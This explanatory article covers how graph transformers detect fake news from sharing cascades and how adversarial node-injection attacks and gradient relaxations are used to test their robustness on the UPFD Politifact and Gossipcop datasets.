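# Adversarial robustness of graph transformers for fake news detection

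## How a model judges news from the way it spreads

Fake news detectors are programs that classify news items as true or false, ideally soon after the items start to circulate. Many detectors use the text. Others use the way an item spreads on a social network, which includes both the accounts that shared it and the account each of them got it from. These detectors represent the spread as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and classify the graph with a neural network. Adversarial robustness is how well such a classifier keeps giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its input, for instance by having a few extra accounts share a story.

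Since 2018, researchers have published many attacks on message-passing networks, an older family of graph models in which each node exchanges information only with its direct neighbours. In graph transformers, a newer family, every node can use information from every other node. Graph transformers went largely untested until Foth, Gosch and colleagues designed attacks for five of them in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025), with fake news detection as one of the test cases.

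### A cascade with five accounts

Suppose a website publishes a story, N. Account A tweets the link at 9:00 and account B does the same at 9:10. C shares the story at 9:20 after seeing A's tweet, D at 9:30 after seeing C's, and E at 9:45 after seeing A's. The graph of this spread is called a cascade. The story is the root, the accounts are the other nodes, and each share is an edge. This cascade has six nodes and five edges (N–A, N–B, A–C, C–D and A–E). It is a tree because exactly one path leads from any account back to the story.

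Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, use three simple measures of such a tree. Size is the number of users involved, depth is the number of hops from the origin, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Counted from N, the example has size 5, depth 3 and maximum breadth 2. (Their own cascades begin at a tweet, so they would count A's and B's tweets as the start of two cascades. The datasets described below join everything under the story.)

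The edges among accounts are partly guesswork. Platforms usually credit every reshare to the original poster, so the raw data do not show that D got the story from C. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, inferred the edges with two rules. If an account follows any earlier sharers, it is linked to the one who shared last, since Twitter's app shows the latest tweets first. If it follows none of them, it is linked to the sharer with the most followers. In the example, C follows only A, so it is linked to A. D follows both A and C, so it is linked to C, who shared later. E follows nobody in the cascade, so it is linked to A, who has the most followers.

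Other reconstruction rules would produce different trees. DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, studied the diffusion of more than 40,000 true and false stories on Twitter and found that the assumptions behind the reconstruction drastically changed the cascades' properties. No ground truth exists to show which rule is right, so later tests that change a story's graph are changing an estimate of how it spread.

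### Why spread might give falsehood away

Vosoughi and colleagues compared about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017 of claims that fact-checkers had rated. False stories travelled farther, faster and deeper than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

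A detector that works from the shape of the tree alone may mostly be picking up cascade size. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data and found that nearly all of the structural difference disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of equal size. False cascades were bigger, and bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader. According to Stanford News (2021), if one true and one false story each reached 100 people, their diffusion patterns would not show which was which. Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020), in *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*, are more optimistic about shape, but they compare articles from mainstream outlets with those from outlets that publish misleading material, including satire and clickbait, and do not test whether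 a given story is true.

Who shares a story looks like a better signal. In the Vosoughi data, people who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently. Dou and colleagues start from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept and pass on what fits one's existing beliefs. If it holds, an account's old posts indicate which stories it is likely to share, and the fact that many accounts with similar histories shared a story is evidence about that story.

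### The UPFD datasets

Dou and colleagues turned this idea into a detection framework, UPFD, and released two datasets with it. Both derive from FakeNewsNet, an earlier collection of news items and their Twitter traffic. Politifact contains political news that journalists and other experts at the Politifact site labelled. Gossipcop contains celebrity news from a site that, according to *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020), scored items from 0 (fake) to 10 (real).

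| | Politifact | Gossipcop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascades | 314 | 5,464 |
| Fake cascades | 157 | 2,732 |
| Nodes in total | 41,054 | 314,262 |
| Edges in total | 40,740 | 308,798 |
| Average nodes per cascade | 131 | 58 |
| Training / validation / test cascades (approx.) | 63 / 31 / 220 | 1,093 / 546 / 3,825 |

In both columns, there are exactly as many more nodes than edges as there are cascades, which must be true if every cascade is a tree. The last row follows from the standard split of 20% for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. This split leaves very few Politifact cascades for training, and each Politifact test cascade accounts for almost half a percentage point of accuracy.

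Half the items in each UPFD dataset are fake, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. This balance comes from how the items were selected, since the original GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet had 5,323 fake items and 16,817 real ones. Accuracy on UPFD is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on everyday news.

Every node carries a feature vector, a list of numbers describing it. The standard loader, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.UPFD*, offers four versions:

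- "profile", 10 numbers from the account's Twitter profile;
- "spacy", 300 numbers that summarise the account's past tweets by averaging word vectors;
- "bert", 768 numbers that summarise the same tweets with BERT, a pretrained language model;
- "content", 310 numbers, made up of a 300-number spaCy text vector and the profile.

For the two history-based versions, Dou and colleagues collected each account's 200 most recent tweets, nearly 20 million in total, and encoded them. They encoded the story's text the same way for the root node. Where an account had been suspended or deleted, they substituted random tweets from other accounts that shared the same story, because dropping the node would have broken the tree. The retweet times are in a separate file, according to the project's description, which is mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *GNN-based Fake News Detection*. The standard features do not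 include speed, one of the clearest differences Vosoughi and colleagues found.

### One step of message passing

A message-passing network starts from these feature vectors and updates them in rounds. In one round it takes the vectors of a node's direct neighbours, combines them in a way that ignores their order (a sum or a mean, for example), and computes the node's new vector from that summary and the old vector:

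$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{h_u^{(l)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ rounds and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. All nodes share the same learned weights, so one trained model runs on graphs of any size.

Suppose the nodes in the example have these values: N has 0, A has 4, B has 2, C has 6, D has 8 and E has 0. Each round replaces a node's value with the average of its old value and the mean of its neighbours' values. In the first round, A's neighbours are N, C and E, whose mean is 2, so A moves from 4 to 3. N's neighbours are A and B, whose mean is 3, so N moves from 0 to 1.5. D is three hops from N, so its value doesn't affect N until the third round. In general, $k$ rounds bring in information from up to $k$ hops away, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications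 Across Domains*.

Four message-passing networks recur in work on cascades, and they differ mainly in how they weight the neighbours:

- GCN, the graph convolutional network, gives each neighbour a fixed weight that depends only on how many links the two nodes have.
- GAT, the graph attention network, learns the weights from the nodes' vectors, so some neighbours count for more than others.
- GraphSAGE averages over a sample of the neighbours and can handle graphs that were absent from training.
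- BiGCN runs graph convolutions over the cascade in two directions, from the root outwards and from the outermost accounts back towards the root.

### Global self-attention

In a graph transformer, distance need not matter. Its central operation is self-attention, which Foth and colleagues write in its basic form as

$$\mathrm{Attn}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(HW_q)(HW_k)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)HW_v$$

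The matrix $H$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each node, so six rows in the example. Three learned matrices, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each row into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. For any two nodes $i$ and $j$, the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, is a raw score $w_{ij}$. The softmax then converts the scores for node $i$ into positive weights that add up to one:

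$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}$$

Node $i$'s new vector is the sum of all the nodes' values, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_{ij}$.

B and D are four hops apart in the example (B–N–A–C–D). A message-passing network needs four rounds to pass information between them, while self-attention needs only one layer. However, each attention operation computes a weight for every ordered pair of nodes. That means 36 weights for six nodes, about 3,400 for an average Gossipcop cascade, and about 17,000 for an average Politifact cascade. Because of this quadratic growth, people mostly use graph transformers on small graphs, and cascades of this size are small enough.

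The formula doesn't use the edges, so plain self-attention gives exactly the same output if the example is rewired into a chain or a star. Graph transformers therefore add information about the edges separately, usually through positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the edges that describe a node's position or how two nodes are related. Some also use the edges to change the attention weights directly, or combine attention with ordinary message passing. Changing an edge can affect the prediction only through components like these.

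### From node vectors to one verdict

After the last layer the model holds one vector per node, but the task calls for a single answer per cascade. Pooling, also called readout, reduces the many vectors to one. Dou and colleagues use the mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} h_v$$

They then concatenate $g$ with the vector of the news text and feed the result to a small two-layer network with two outputs, one for fake and one for real. Graphormer, one of the transformers that Foth and colleagues attack, summarizes the graph differently, by adding an artificial node and using that node's final vector.

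With mean pooling, each node in an average Gossipcop cascade directly contributes 1/58 of the summary. An account's indirect contribution can be larger, because its features also enter other nodes' vectors through messages or attention. In the UPFD design, the text vector reaches the classifier by a separate route that changes to the sharers cannot affect.

### How much of the accuracy needs the graph

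Dou and colleagues got their best results from GraphSAGE with BERT features, which averaged 84.62% accuracy on Politifact and 97.23% on Gossipcop over five runs. With profile features alone, the same network reached 77.38% and 92.19%. Classifiers that used only the news text reached at most 76.47% and 85.76%. Information about the sharers clearly helps, adding roughly 8 points on Politifact and 11 on Gossipcop.

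Whether the links between the sharers are worth anything is less clear. Dou and colleagues deleted all the edges from a version of their model and kept the node features. Accuracy fell from 85.61% to 81.63% on Politifact and from 95.47% to 93.92% on Gossipcop. (The paper prints "Politifact" beside both pairs, but the second pair can only belong to Gossipcop.)

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, put the question more directly. They compared five graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that averages a cascade's node features and never sees an edge. Two of the five are older fake news detectors: GCNFN, which combines graph layers with text features, and GNNCL, which groups nodes into clusters before classifying. These are the accuracies in their results table, with 95% confidence intervals:

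| Model | Gossipcop | Politifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| MLP, no edges | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

Karn and Jensen conclude that the MLP matches the graph networks or trails them by a point or two. This is mostly right for Gossipcop, except for GCNFN, whose lead need not come from the edges because it feeds in text features separately. On Politifact, the MLP is 8 points behind GCNFN in the table, but the paper's running text reports 80.93% for the MLP, less than 2 points behind, and does not explain the difference. The intervals are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from either figure. The numbers are also not directly comparable with those of Dou and colleagues, because Karn and Jensen used tenfold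 cross-validation, which trains on far more than 20% of the data.

When Karn and Jensen rewired the edges at random, accuracy on Gossipcop stayed above 90%. When they kept the edges and shuffled the node features across the whole dataset, GAT and GraphSAGE dropped to chance, but GCN and GNNCL stayed at around 80%. They attribute the remaining accuracy to traces such as the size or density of the graph. That would fit Juul and Ugander's finding that false cascades differ from true ones mainly in size.

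Part of the reason is that most of these trees are close to stars. Karn and Jensen measure this by the share of the other nodes that attach directly to the root. That share is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, in the five-account example, and it averages 0.77 on Gossipcop and 0.61 on Politifact. In a pure star any two accounts are two hops apart, so two rounds of message passing can carry information between them, and the long reach of a graph transformer adds little. The graph networks can use structure when it helps separate the classes. They easily beat the MLP on synthetic graphs where Karn and Jensen made the features pure noise and let only the structure differ between classes.

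*Network Prebunking Problem* (2025), a study of how to target warnings about misinformation, merged all the Gossipcop cascades into one network with only 75,915 distinct nodes, according to its dataset description. The average account must therefore appear in about four Gossipcop cascades, compared with about 1.3 on Politifact. A model could score well on Gossipcop partly by recognising accounts that habitually share gossip, which it could do without using any edges.

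Changing the edges could still fool a detector despite these results. Karn and Jensen trained their models on the shuffled graphs, which showed that a model can learn the task without meaningful edges. A model trained on the real edges may still depend on them, even if another model can reach high accuracy without them. Only an attack on the trained model can measure how sensitive it is to the graph.

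### What an attacker changes and knows

The detector is a function $f_\theta(A, X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. $X$ contains the node features, and $\theta$ is the set of weights learned in training. An evasion attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the input at test time, either by adding accounts to a cascade (node injection) or by changing links between existing nodes (edge perturbation). A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns a worse $\theta$.

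Evasion is a more relevant threat than poisoning for a detector of this kind, because the model trains on old stories and then classifies each new story as a separate graph. Someone who wants a false story to pass can influence who shares it, but usually had no influence over the training set. Foth and colleagues also focus on evasion. They argue that poisoning matters most when a model trains and predicts on a single graph, a setting in which people rarely use graph transformers. The argument is weaker if the operator keeps retraining on recent cascades, since manipulated ones would then enter the training data.

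Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model and the data in full, including the weights, and can calculate how any small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the inside of the model is hidden. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) also assume that the attacker does not know what sort of graph the detector builds. It might be a cascade, a graph linking users to the stories they shared, or a graph linking stories that have sharers in common. To work around this, attackers often train a surrogate, a stand-in model of their own, and plan the attack on that. With grey-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture and the training data but not the weights. Papers define grey-box access differently, so a study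 needs to list what its attacker can see.

Foth and colleagues assume white-box access. An outsider would seldom have it, but a developer checking their own detector always does.

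## Deciding what the attacker may change

A robustness test searches for the altered cascade on which the detector does worst, so the tester must first settle which alterations count. Foth and colleagues set up the search as

$$\max_{\tilde A\,:\ \|\tilde A-A\|_0\,\le\,\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)\big)$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the altered adjacency matrix, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is a score that rises as the detector's answer gets worse, and the budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of links the attacker may add or remove. Loosening the condition under the "max" can lower but never raise the accuracy found by a perfect search, because the attacker keeps every earlier option. If the condition is too loose, the damage comes from cascades that nobody could produce. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), a shared test suite for graph models, treats changes to an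 existing graph and the injection of new nodes as separate scenarios and specifies what the attacker knows and may do.

### Rewriting who reposted whom

The five-account cascade from earlier (N–A, N–B, A–C, C–D and A–E) has 15 pairs of nodes, so a single edge perturbation can delete one of five links or add one of ten. None of the 15 results is a valid cascade. Deleting A–C cuts C and D off from the story. Adding B–E makes a loop, as if E had got the story from both A and B. The smallest change that leaves a tree is a swap, such as deleting A–C and adding B–C, which uses two units of budget.

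An outsider could hardly make such a swap, because someone who controls a few accounts can decide what those accounts share but not whom C reposted. Zhu and colleagues object that edge perturbation may break the chain of reposts, and that such a break is easy to discover. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker add shares but not delete them, since the platform's database may keep a record of a deleted share. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) rules out all changes to existing accounts and their connections as impractical.

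Edge perturbation is still useful here because the links in UPFD are inferred and some are probably wrong. A tester could check whether the verdict would change if the reconstruction rule had attached C to B. A worst-case search would overstate the problem, since ordinary reconstruction errors aren't chosen to do the most damage. Foth and colleagues do not run this test on the news cascades. They use edge perturbation on two other datasets: CLUSTER, a set of synthetic graphs whose nodes the model must sort into six clusters, and Reddit Threads, where a link means that one user replied to another.

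### Adding accounts

Node injection keeps the five original links and adds a new node, such as an account Z that reposts from D. Anyone with an account can share a public story, so this attack is much closer to what a real adversary could do.

Even so, whether the original links stay fixed depends on when Z shares. If Z shares at 10:00, after everyone else, they don't change. But if Z shares at 9:15 and C follows Z, the UPFD reconstruction rules link C to Z instead of A, because Z shared more recently. An early Z with many followers could also be linked to later sharers who follow nobody in the cascade. A test that freezes the original links therefore represents accounts that join late or don't affect how later sharers are linked.

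The rules also limit where Z can be placed, because its position depends on whom it follows. The attack by Foth and colleagues ignores follower relations and can attach a new account to any node in the cascade.

### The constraints in the central study

For the news cascades, Foth and colleagues allow a change only under these conditions:

- The links of the attacked cascade stay as they are.
- Every added node already exists in another cascade of the dataset. It brings its features along and leaves its old links behind.
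- The roots of other cascades are not eligible, because a root's features describe a news text rather than an account.
- The result must be a tree. If it isn't, the program replaces it with its maximum spanning tree.

To implement this, they add all the eligible outside nodes to the cascade's graph as isolated points, treat injection as ordinary link-adding on the enlarged graph, and then delete every node that is still unconnected. Because the pool is so large, the search considers only links between an outside node and a node of the original cascade. Otherwise, most of the budget would go to links between two outside nodes, which don't connect to the cascade. New accounts therefore cannot repost from one another, so the test leaves out groups of planted accounts that form their own chain.

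If every other cascade in the dataset is eligible, the attacker can still choose from about 40,600 outside accounts for an average Politifact cascade and attach each one in any of 131 places, which gives about 5.3 million possible links. An average Gossipcop cascade has about 17.9 million.

The spanning tree removes any loops the search creates. Suppose the search links Z to both B and D. The graph then contains the loop N–B–Z–D–C–A–N, so one link must be removed. A maximum spanning tree connects all the nodes without loops and keeps the largest possible total weight. As long as the original links have the greatest weight, they all remain and Z loses the weaker of its two links. The attacker has then spent two units of budget to add one account, so the budget is an upper limit on the number of added accounts.

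Foth and colleagues describe the outcome as impersonating an existing user who retweets the article. The resulting graph has the shape of a valid repost tree, though the UPFD rules would not necessarily have produced it. The pool consists of nodes, and many accounts recur across Gossipcop cascades, so the same person can be in the pool several times. The definition of the pool also does not exclude someone who has already shared the story under attack.

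### Borrowed and invented features

Most injection attacks also choose the features of the new nodes. This is a problem when the features are language-model embeddings, as in the experiments by Foth and colleagues, which use the BERT version of UPFD. An attacker who can choose all 768 numbers freely may create an embedding that no set of tweets would produce. Zhu and colleagues make this objection to earlier injection methods, because nobody can turn the embeddings those methods generate back into real attributes.

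Borrowing a real account's features avoids the difficulty. It also means Foth and colleagues don't have to define how odd an invented account may look, which they consider somewhat subjective. Because the features are fixed, the attacker can choose only which accounts to add and where to attach them, which suits a study of how transformers handle structure.

Wan and colleagues could invent features more safely because theirs were readable. They attacked a detector trained on the Vosoughi data, in which each node has properties such as account age, number of followers and verified status. They set each property of a new account by hand:

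| Property | Value for an added account |
| --- | --- |
| Topic of the rumour | Same as the rest of the cascade |
| Date of the tweet | Latest in the cascade |
| Account age, followers, accounts followed | Lowest in the cascade |
| Verified, was retweeted | Lowest in the cascade (in practice "no", unless every other node has "yes") |
| Past activity | Median of the cascade |

The result is a plausible new account, and the late date fits the assumption that the earlier links do not change. But new accounts with few followers were typical of false news in the Vosoughi data, so adding them should make a story look more false if the detector has learned that pattern. An attacker with borrowed accounts can pick ones whose histories are more typical of true news.

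Newer methods generate the features automatically. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which covers fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance fraud, generates the features and links of all new nodes together, so that each can depend on the other. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) picks the links first and then generates features that resemble those of existing nodes. This makes the new nodes harder to spot, but it does not guarantee that an account with those features could exist.

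One weakness of borrowing is that the test lets the attacker choose freely among tens of thousands of histories, each belonging to somebody. A real adversary would have far fewer to choose from. Foth and colleagues note that a tester can restrict the pool where using all nodes is not sensible or feasible. Limiting it to a small random sample of accounts would be a simple way to measure how much of the damage depends on this freedom.

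### What the budgets mean in accounts

Foth and colleagues set their budgets as a percentage of the cascade's edges. Wan and colleagues let the attacker add up to 5% more nodes, each with no more links than the average existing node (just under two in a tree). Zhu and colleagues set the budget equal to the number of people who originally shared the story, with one new post for each added participant. The table converts each budget to a number of accounts, based on a cascade of average size.

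| Budget | Politifact (131 nodes, 130 edges) | Gossipcop (58 nodes, 57 edges) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of edges | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2% of edges | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% of edges | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 10% of edges | 13 | 5.7 |
| 25% of edges | 32.5 | 14.3 |
| 5% of nodes, as in Wan and colleagues | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Original number of sharers, as in Zhu and colleagues | 130 | 57 |

After rounding down, a 2% budget allows two added accounts on Politifact and one on Gossipcop, and a 10% budget allows 13 and five, respectively. The 5% rule in Wan and colleagues is almost the same as 5% of edges, because a tree has one fewer edge than nodes. The default budget in Zhu and colleagues doubles the number of sharers, which is 50 times the 2% budget, although they also report results for smaller budgets.

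These numbers could change depending on how the program counts edges. An undirected link fills two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a program that counted entries would allow twice as many accounts as the table does. Foth and colleagues define the budget as a number of edge flips, so the table counts each repost once.

The other is rounding, which matters most for small cascades. Two per cent of a cascade with fewer than 50 edges is less than one edge. If the program rounds down, the attacker cannot change such a cascade, and the accuracy reported at 2% partly reflects unattacked graphs. If it always allows at least one edge, a ten-edge cascade can change by 10% even though the stated limit is 2%. Since the Gossipcop average is 57 edges, cascades below 50 are probably common. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the number of accounts added to each cascade alongside the percentage.

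Equal percentages can also require different amounts of effort on different datasets. According to Foth and colleagues, 2% of the edges averages 40 links on CLUSTER and one on Gossipcop.

### Does it take too many accounts?

Wang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on UPFD, decided against attacking cascades. They call the cascade "infeasible for adversarial attacks" because the attacker would need many users to share a story before its classification flipped. They add that simple outlier measurements would easily detect this. They instead attack a graph that links users to all the stories they have shared, where a controlled account can influence the classification of one story by sharing others.

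They give no number for "a lot", but the budgets above allow a rough check. Foth and colleagues report that changing 2% of the edges can halve the accuracy of some transformers. In a cascade of average size, that means adding one to three accounts. The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim about how many accounts an attack needs. It fits Zhu and colleagues' default budget much better, since adding 130 shares to a story that had 130 is a large operation.

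The objection still partly holds for stories that spread widely, because percentage budgets grow with the cascade. The top 1% of false cascades in the Vosoughi data reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, so a 2% budget would be 20 to 2,000 accounts. Platforms would also most want to classify these stories correctly.

The small numbers also come from tests with an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can choose any account in the pool. Each account counts equally against the attack budget, as one edge. In Wang and colleagues' study, the attacker instead controls cheap bots with little history or influence, expensive crowd workers with credible profiles and more influence, and an intermediate group called cyborgs. The attacker has fewest of the most influential accounts. If the one account that flips a verdict must have a long and credible history, counting only the number of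 accounts understates the resources the attack requires. Neither study measures how many accounts an adversary would have to control to have a suitable one, and the feasibility of small attacks depends heavily on that number.

### Would the added accounts stand out?

Whether simple outlier measurements would catch the attack is a separate matter, and Foth and colleagues test one such measurement. It uses homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Chen and colleagues proposed the measure in 2022 because injected nodes often differ visibly from their neighbours. For a node $u$ with features $X_u$, it is

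$$h_u=\cos(X_u,\,r_u),\qquad r_u=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}$$

The vector $r_u$ is a sum of the neighbours' features, weighted so that neighbours with few links count for more. Here $d_v$ is the number of links node $v$ has. The score $h_u$ is the cosine of the angle between this sum and the node's own features. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

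Suppose accounts had only two features, with C at (0.8, 0.6) and D at (1, 0). D's only neighbour is C, and D's score is 0.8. Z, with features (0.6, 0.8), then attaches to D. Z has only one link, so its score is its cosine with D, 0.6. D now has two neighbours, and its score falls to 0.69.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using the score as a defence, by removing any node in a new graph that scores below the lowest value in the training graphs. With a training minimum of 0.65, this filter would remove Z and keep D.

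Foth and colleagues computed the score for every node in the training cascades and in the first 50 test cascades, before and after attack, at budgets of 5% and 25%. They found no significant shift towards lower values on either dataset. On Gossipcop, the larger budget raised homophily overall for most models, though the highest values dropped slightly for Polynormer, one of the five transformers. No attacked cascade had a score below the training minimum, so the filter would have removed none of them.

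The result is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because the added accounts are real users and the data were already highly homophilic. The test is also fairly easy to pass. The filter's threshold comes from the single least typical node among roughly 8,000 in the Politifact training set, or 63,000 for Gossipcop, so one odd but genuine account is enough to make the filter useless. At a 5% budget, fewer than one node in twenty is new, so even quite unusual additions would barely change the overall distribution. The 25% result is better evidence because about a fifth of the nodes are new. Comparing each added account with the other sharers of the same story would be a stricter test still.

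So this outlier measure misses the attack. Others might catch it, especially ones that use data missing from the standard features, such as the timing of the shares. At the budget Zhu and colleagues use, a sudden doubling of the number of sharers could itself be a warning sign.

### When the right answer changes too

Adversarial tests assume that the correct label stays the same when the input changes, but this assumption can fail for graphs. In CLUSTER, a node's links are most of the evidence for which cluster it belongs to, so an attacker who replaces enough of them has in effect moved the node to another cluster, and the model should change its answer. For attacks on single nodes in that dataset, Foth and colleagues call a budget small to moderate if it covers at most half as many links as the node has neighbours, and large if it covers up to the full number. Beyond that, they see a high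 risk that the graph's meaning has changed, citing *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023). That paper's code, in the GitHub repository *revisiting robustness*, analyses a model's classic robustness and a "semantic-aware" version that accounts for such changes. It also checks for over-robustness, in which a model keeps its old answer after the correct one has changed.

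Reddit Threads has a similar problem. Each thread is labeled as a discussion or not, and because the nodes have no features, the model classifies threads from the pattern of replies alone. The largest budgets let the attacker change 80% of the links, so some of the altered threads presumably no longer match their original labels.

A news story is different because its label comes from fact-checkers or a rating site. Adding accounts doesn't make a false story true, so the label stays valid at any budget, but it does change the evidence available to the detector. A detector like UPFD assumes that the sharers reveal something about the story, and at the budget of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker has planted half the sharers. A model that changes its verdict under those conditions may be weighing the evidence as it was trained to, in which case the weakness lies in judging news by its audience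 at all. A model that changes its verdict because one account joined 57 others is much harder to defend. Small budgets are therefore better for comparing architectures, since failures there reveal more about how the model uses the graph.

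## How graph transformers read a graph, and how to make them differentiable

An average Politifact cascade has about 5.3 million possible links, so a budget of two allows more than ten trillion pairs, too many for a tester to run the detector on each one. If the detector's output changes smoothly with each entry of the adjacency matrix, the gradients from one backward pass estimate how much each candidate link would raise the attack score.

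A derivative describes what happens when a number changes slightly, so the model must be able to process links with fractional weights. Most message-passing networks need little adjustment to do this. In a GCN, for example, a link of weight 0.4 passes on a weaker message than a full link. For graph transformers, the tester usually has to build a relaxation, a version of the model that accepts fractional links. Foth and colleagues built relaxations of Graphormer, GRIT and SAN in a workshop paper, *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), and added GPS and Polynormer in the 2025 study.

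### Where the gradient disappears

If the tester considers adding a link of weight 0.4 between a new account Z and D in the five-account cascade (N–A, N–B, A–C, C–D and A–E), D goes from having one link to having 1.4. Graphormer stores a learned vector for each possible number of links, so it has vectors for 1 and 2 but none for 1.4. Rounding down would let the program run, but the output would stay the same until the weight reached 1, then jump. The gradient would be zero everywhere except at the jump, where it would be undefined.

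Hop counts cause the same problem because they are whole numbers. Neighbour lists do too, because a node is either on the list or not. SAN, for instance, uses one set of attention weights for linked pairs of nodes and another for unlinked pairs, so a link of weight 0.4 belongs to neither group.

Foth and colleagues used gradients rather than trial-and-error search for two reasons. The search problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and gradient-based attacks have usually been the most effective against graph networks.

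### Three principles for a relaxation

Foth and colleagues require three things of a relaxed model $\tilde f_\theta$:

- On any graph whose links are all 0 or 1, it gives the same output as the original model, so $\tilde f_\theta(A)=f_\theta(A)$.
- Between such graphs its output varies continuously with the link weights, and it has a derivative almost everywhere.
- It does not need excessively more time or memory than the original.

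A function that is differentiable almost everywhere can still have kinks, where it has no derivative. Foth and colleagues compare this with ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks that returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. ReLU has no derivative at 0, but networks that use it still train well because the software uses the slope on one side.

The principles allow many relaxations, because functions that agree on all whole-number graphs and are continuous in between can still have very different slopes. Foth and colleagues leave finding the best relaxation to future work. A poor choice can make the search miss damaging changes, so the detector looks more robust than it is. It cannot create false failures if the tester scores the final, whole-number cascade on the original model.

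### Five ways of using the edges

The five models cover the three common families of positional encodings listed by Foth and colleagues: pairwise shortest paths, random walks and the Laplacian spectrum. Some researchers use "positional" only for encodings of where a node sits and call encodings of its surroundings "structural". Here, "positional encoding" covers both because the distinction doesn't affect the relaxations.

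The table shows how the edges enter each model and which settings Foth and colleagues chose for the news data after a random search over many configurations.

| Model | How the edges enter | Gossipcop setting | Politifact setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer | Number of links per node, hop counts between nodes | Links up to 21, hops up to 8 | Links up to 31, hops up to 10 |
| GRIT | Random-walk probabilities, number of links per node | Walk length 6 | Walk length 9 |
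| SAN | Laplacian eigenvectors, separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | 24 eigenvectors | 10 eigenvectors |
| GPS | Laplacian eigenvectors, message passing | 10 eigenvectors | 10 eigenvectors |
| Polynormer | Attention restricted to neighbours | 13 local and 4 global layers | 3 local and 1 global layer |

### Graphormer

Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*, built Graphormer by making two main additions to a standard transformer. One puts the degree of a node, its number of links, into the input:

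$$h_i^{(0)} = x_i + z_{\deg(v_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's feature vector and $z$ is a table with one learned vector per degree. The other changes the raw attention score $w_{ij}$ according to the number of hops between the two nodes:

$$\hat w_{ij} = w_{ij} + b_{\mathrm{spd}(v_i,v_j)}$$

The model learns one number $b$ for each shortest-path distance and uses the same numbers in every layer. If $b$ falls as the distance grows, nodes pay more attention to others nearby. Pairs with no path between them have a value of their own. (Graphormer can also use features of the links along the path, such as the type of a chemical bond, but UPFD links have no features.)

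Adding one account to a cascade changes very little of this. Wherever the account attaches to the tree, the distances between existing nodes stay the same, and only one existing node's degree rises. In a cascade of average size and shape, the root has about 44 links on Gossipcop and 79 on Politifact, well above the caps of 21 and 31 in the table. If the model treats all degrees above the cap alike, as models with such caps normally do, adding another account at the root doesn't change the root's vector.

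The new account's own features can still affect the prediction directly, wherever the account attaches to the graph. Both news versions of Graphormer make their prediction from the artificial node that summarises the graph, and Ying and colleagues gave that node a separate attention bias, which is the same for every node it attends to.

Foth and colleagues handle fractional degrees by interpolating linearly between neighbouring entries of the table. In the example, D's degree of 1.4 gives the vector $0.6\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_2$.

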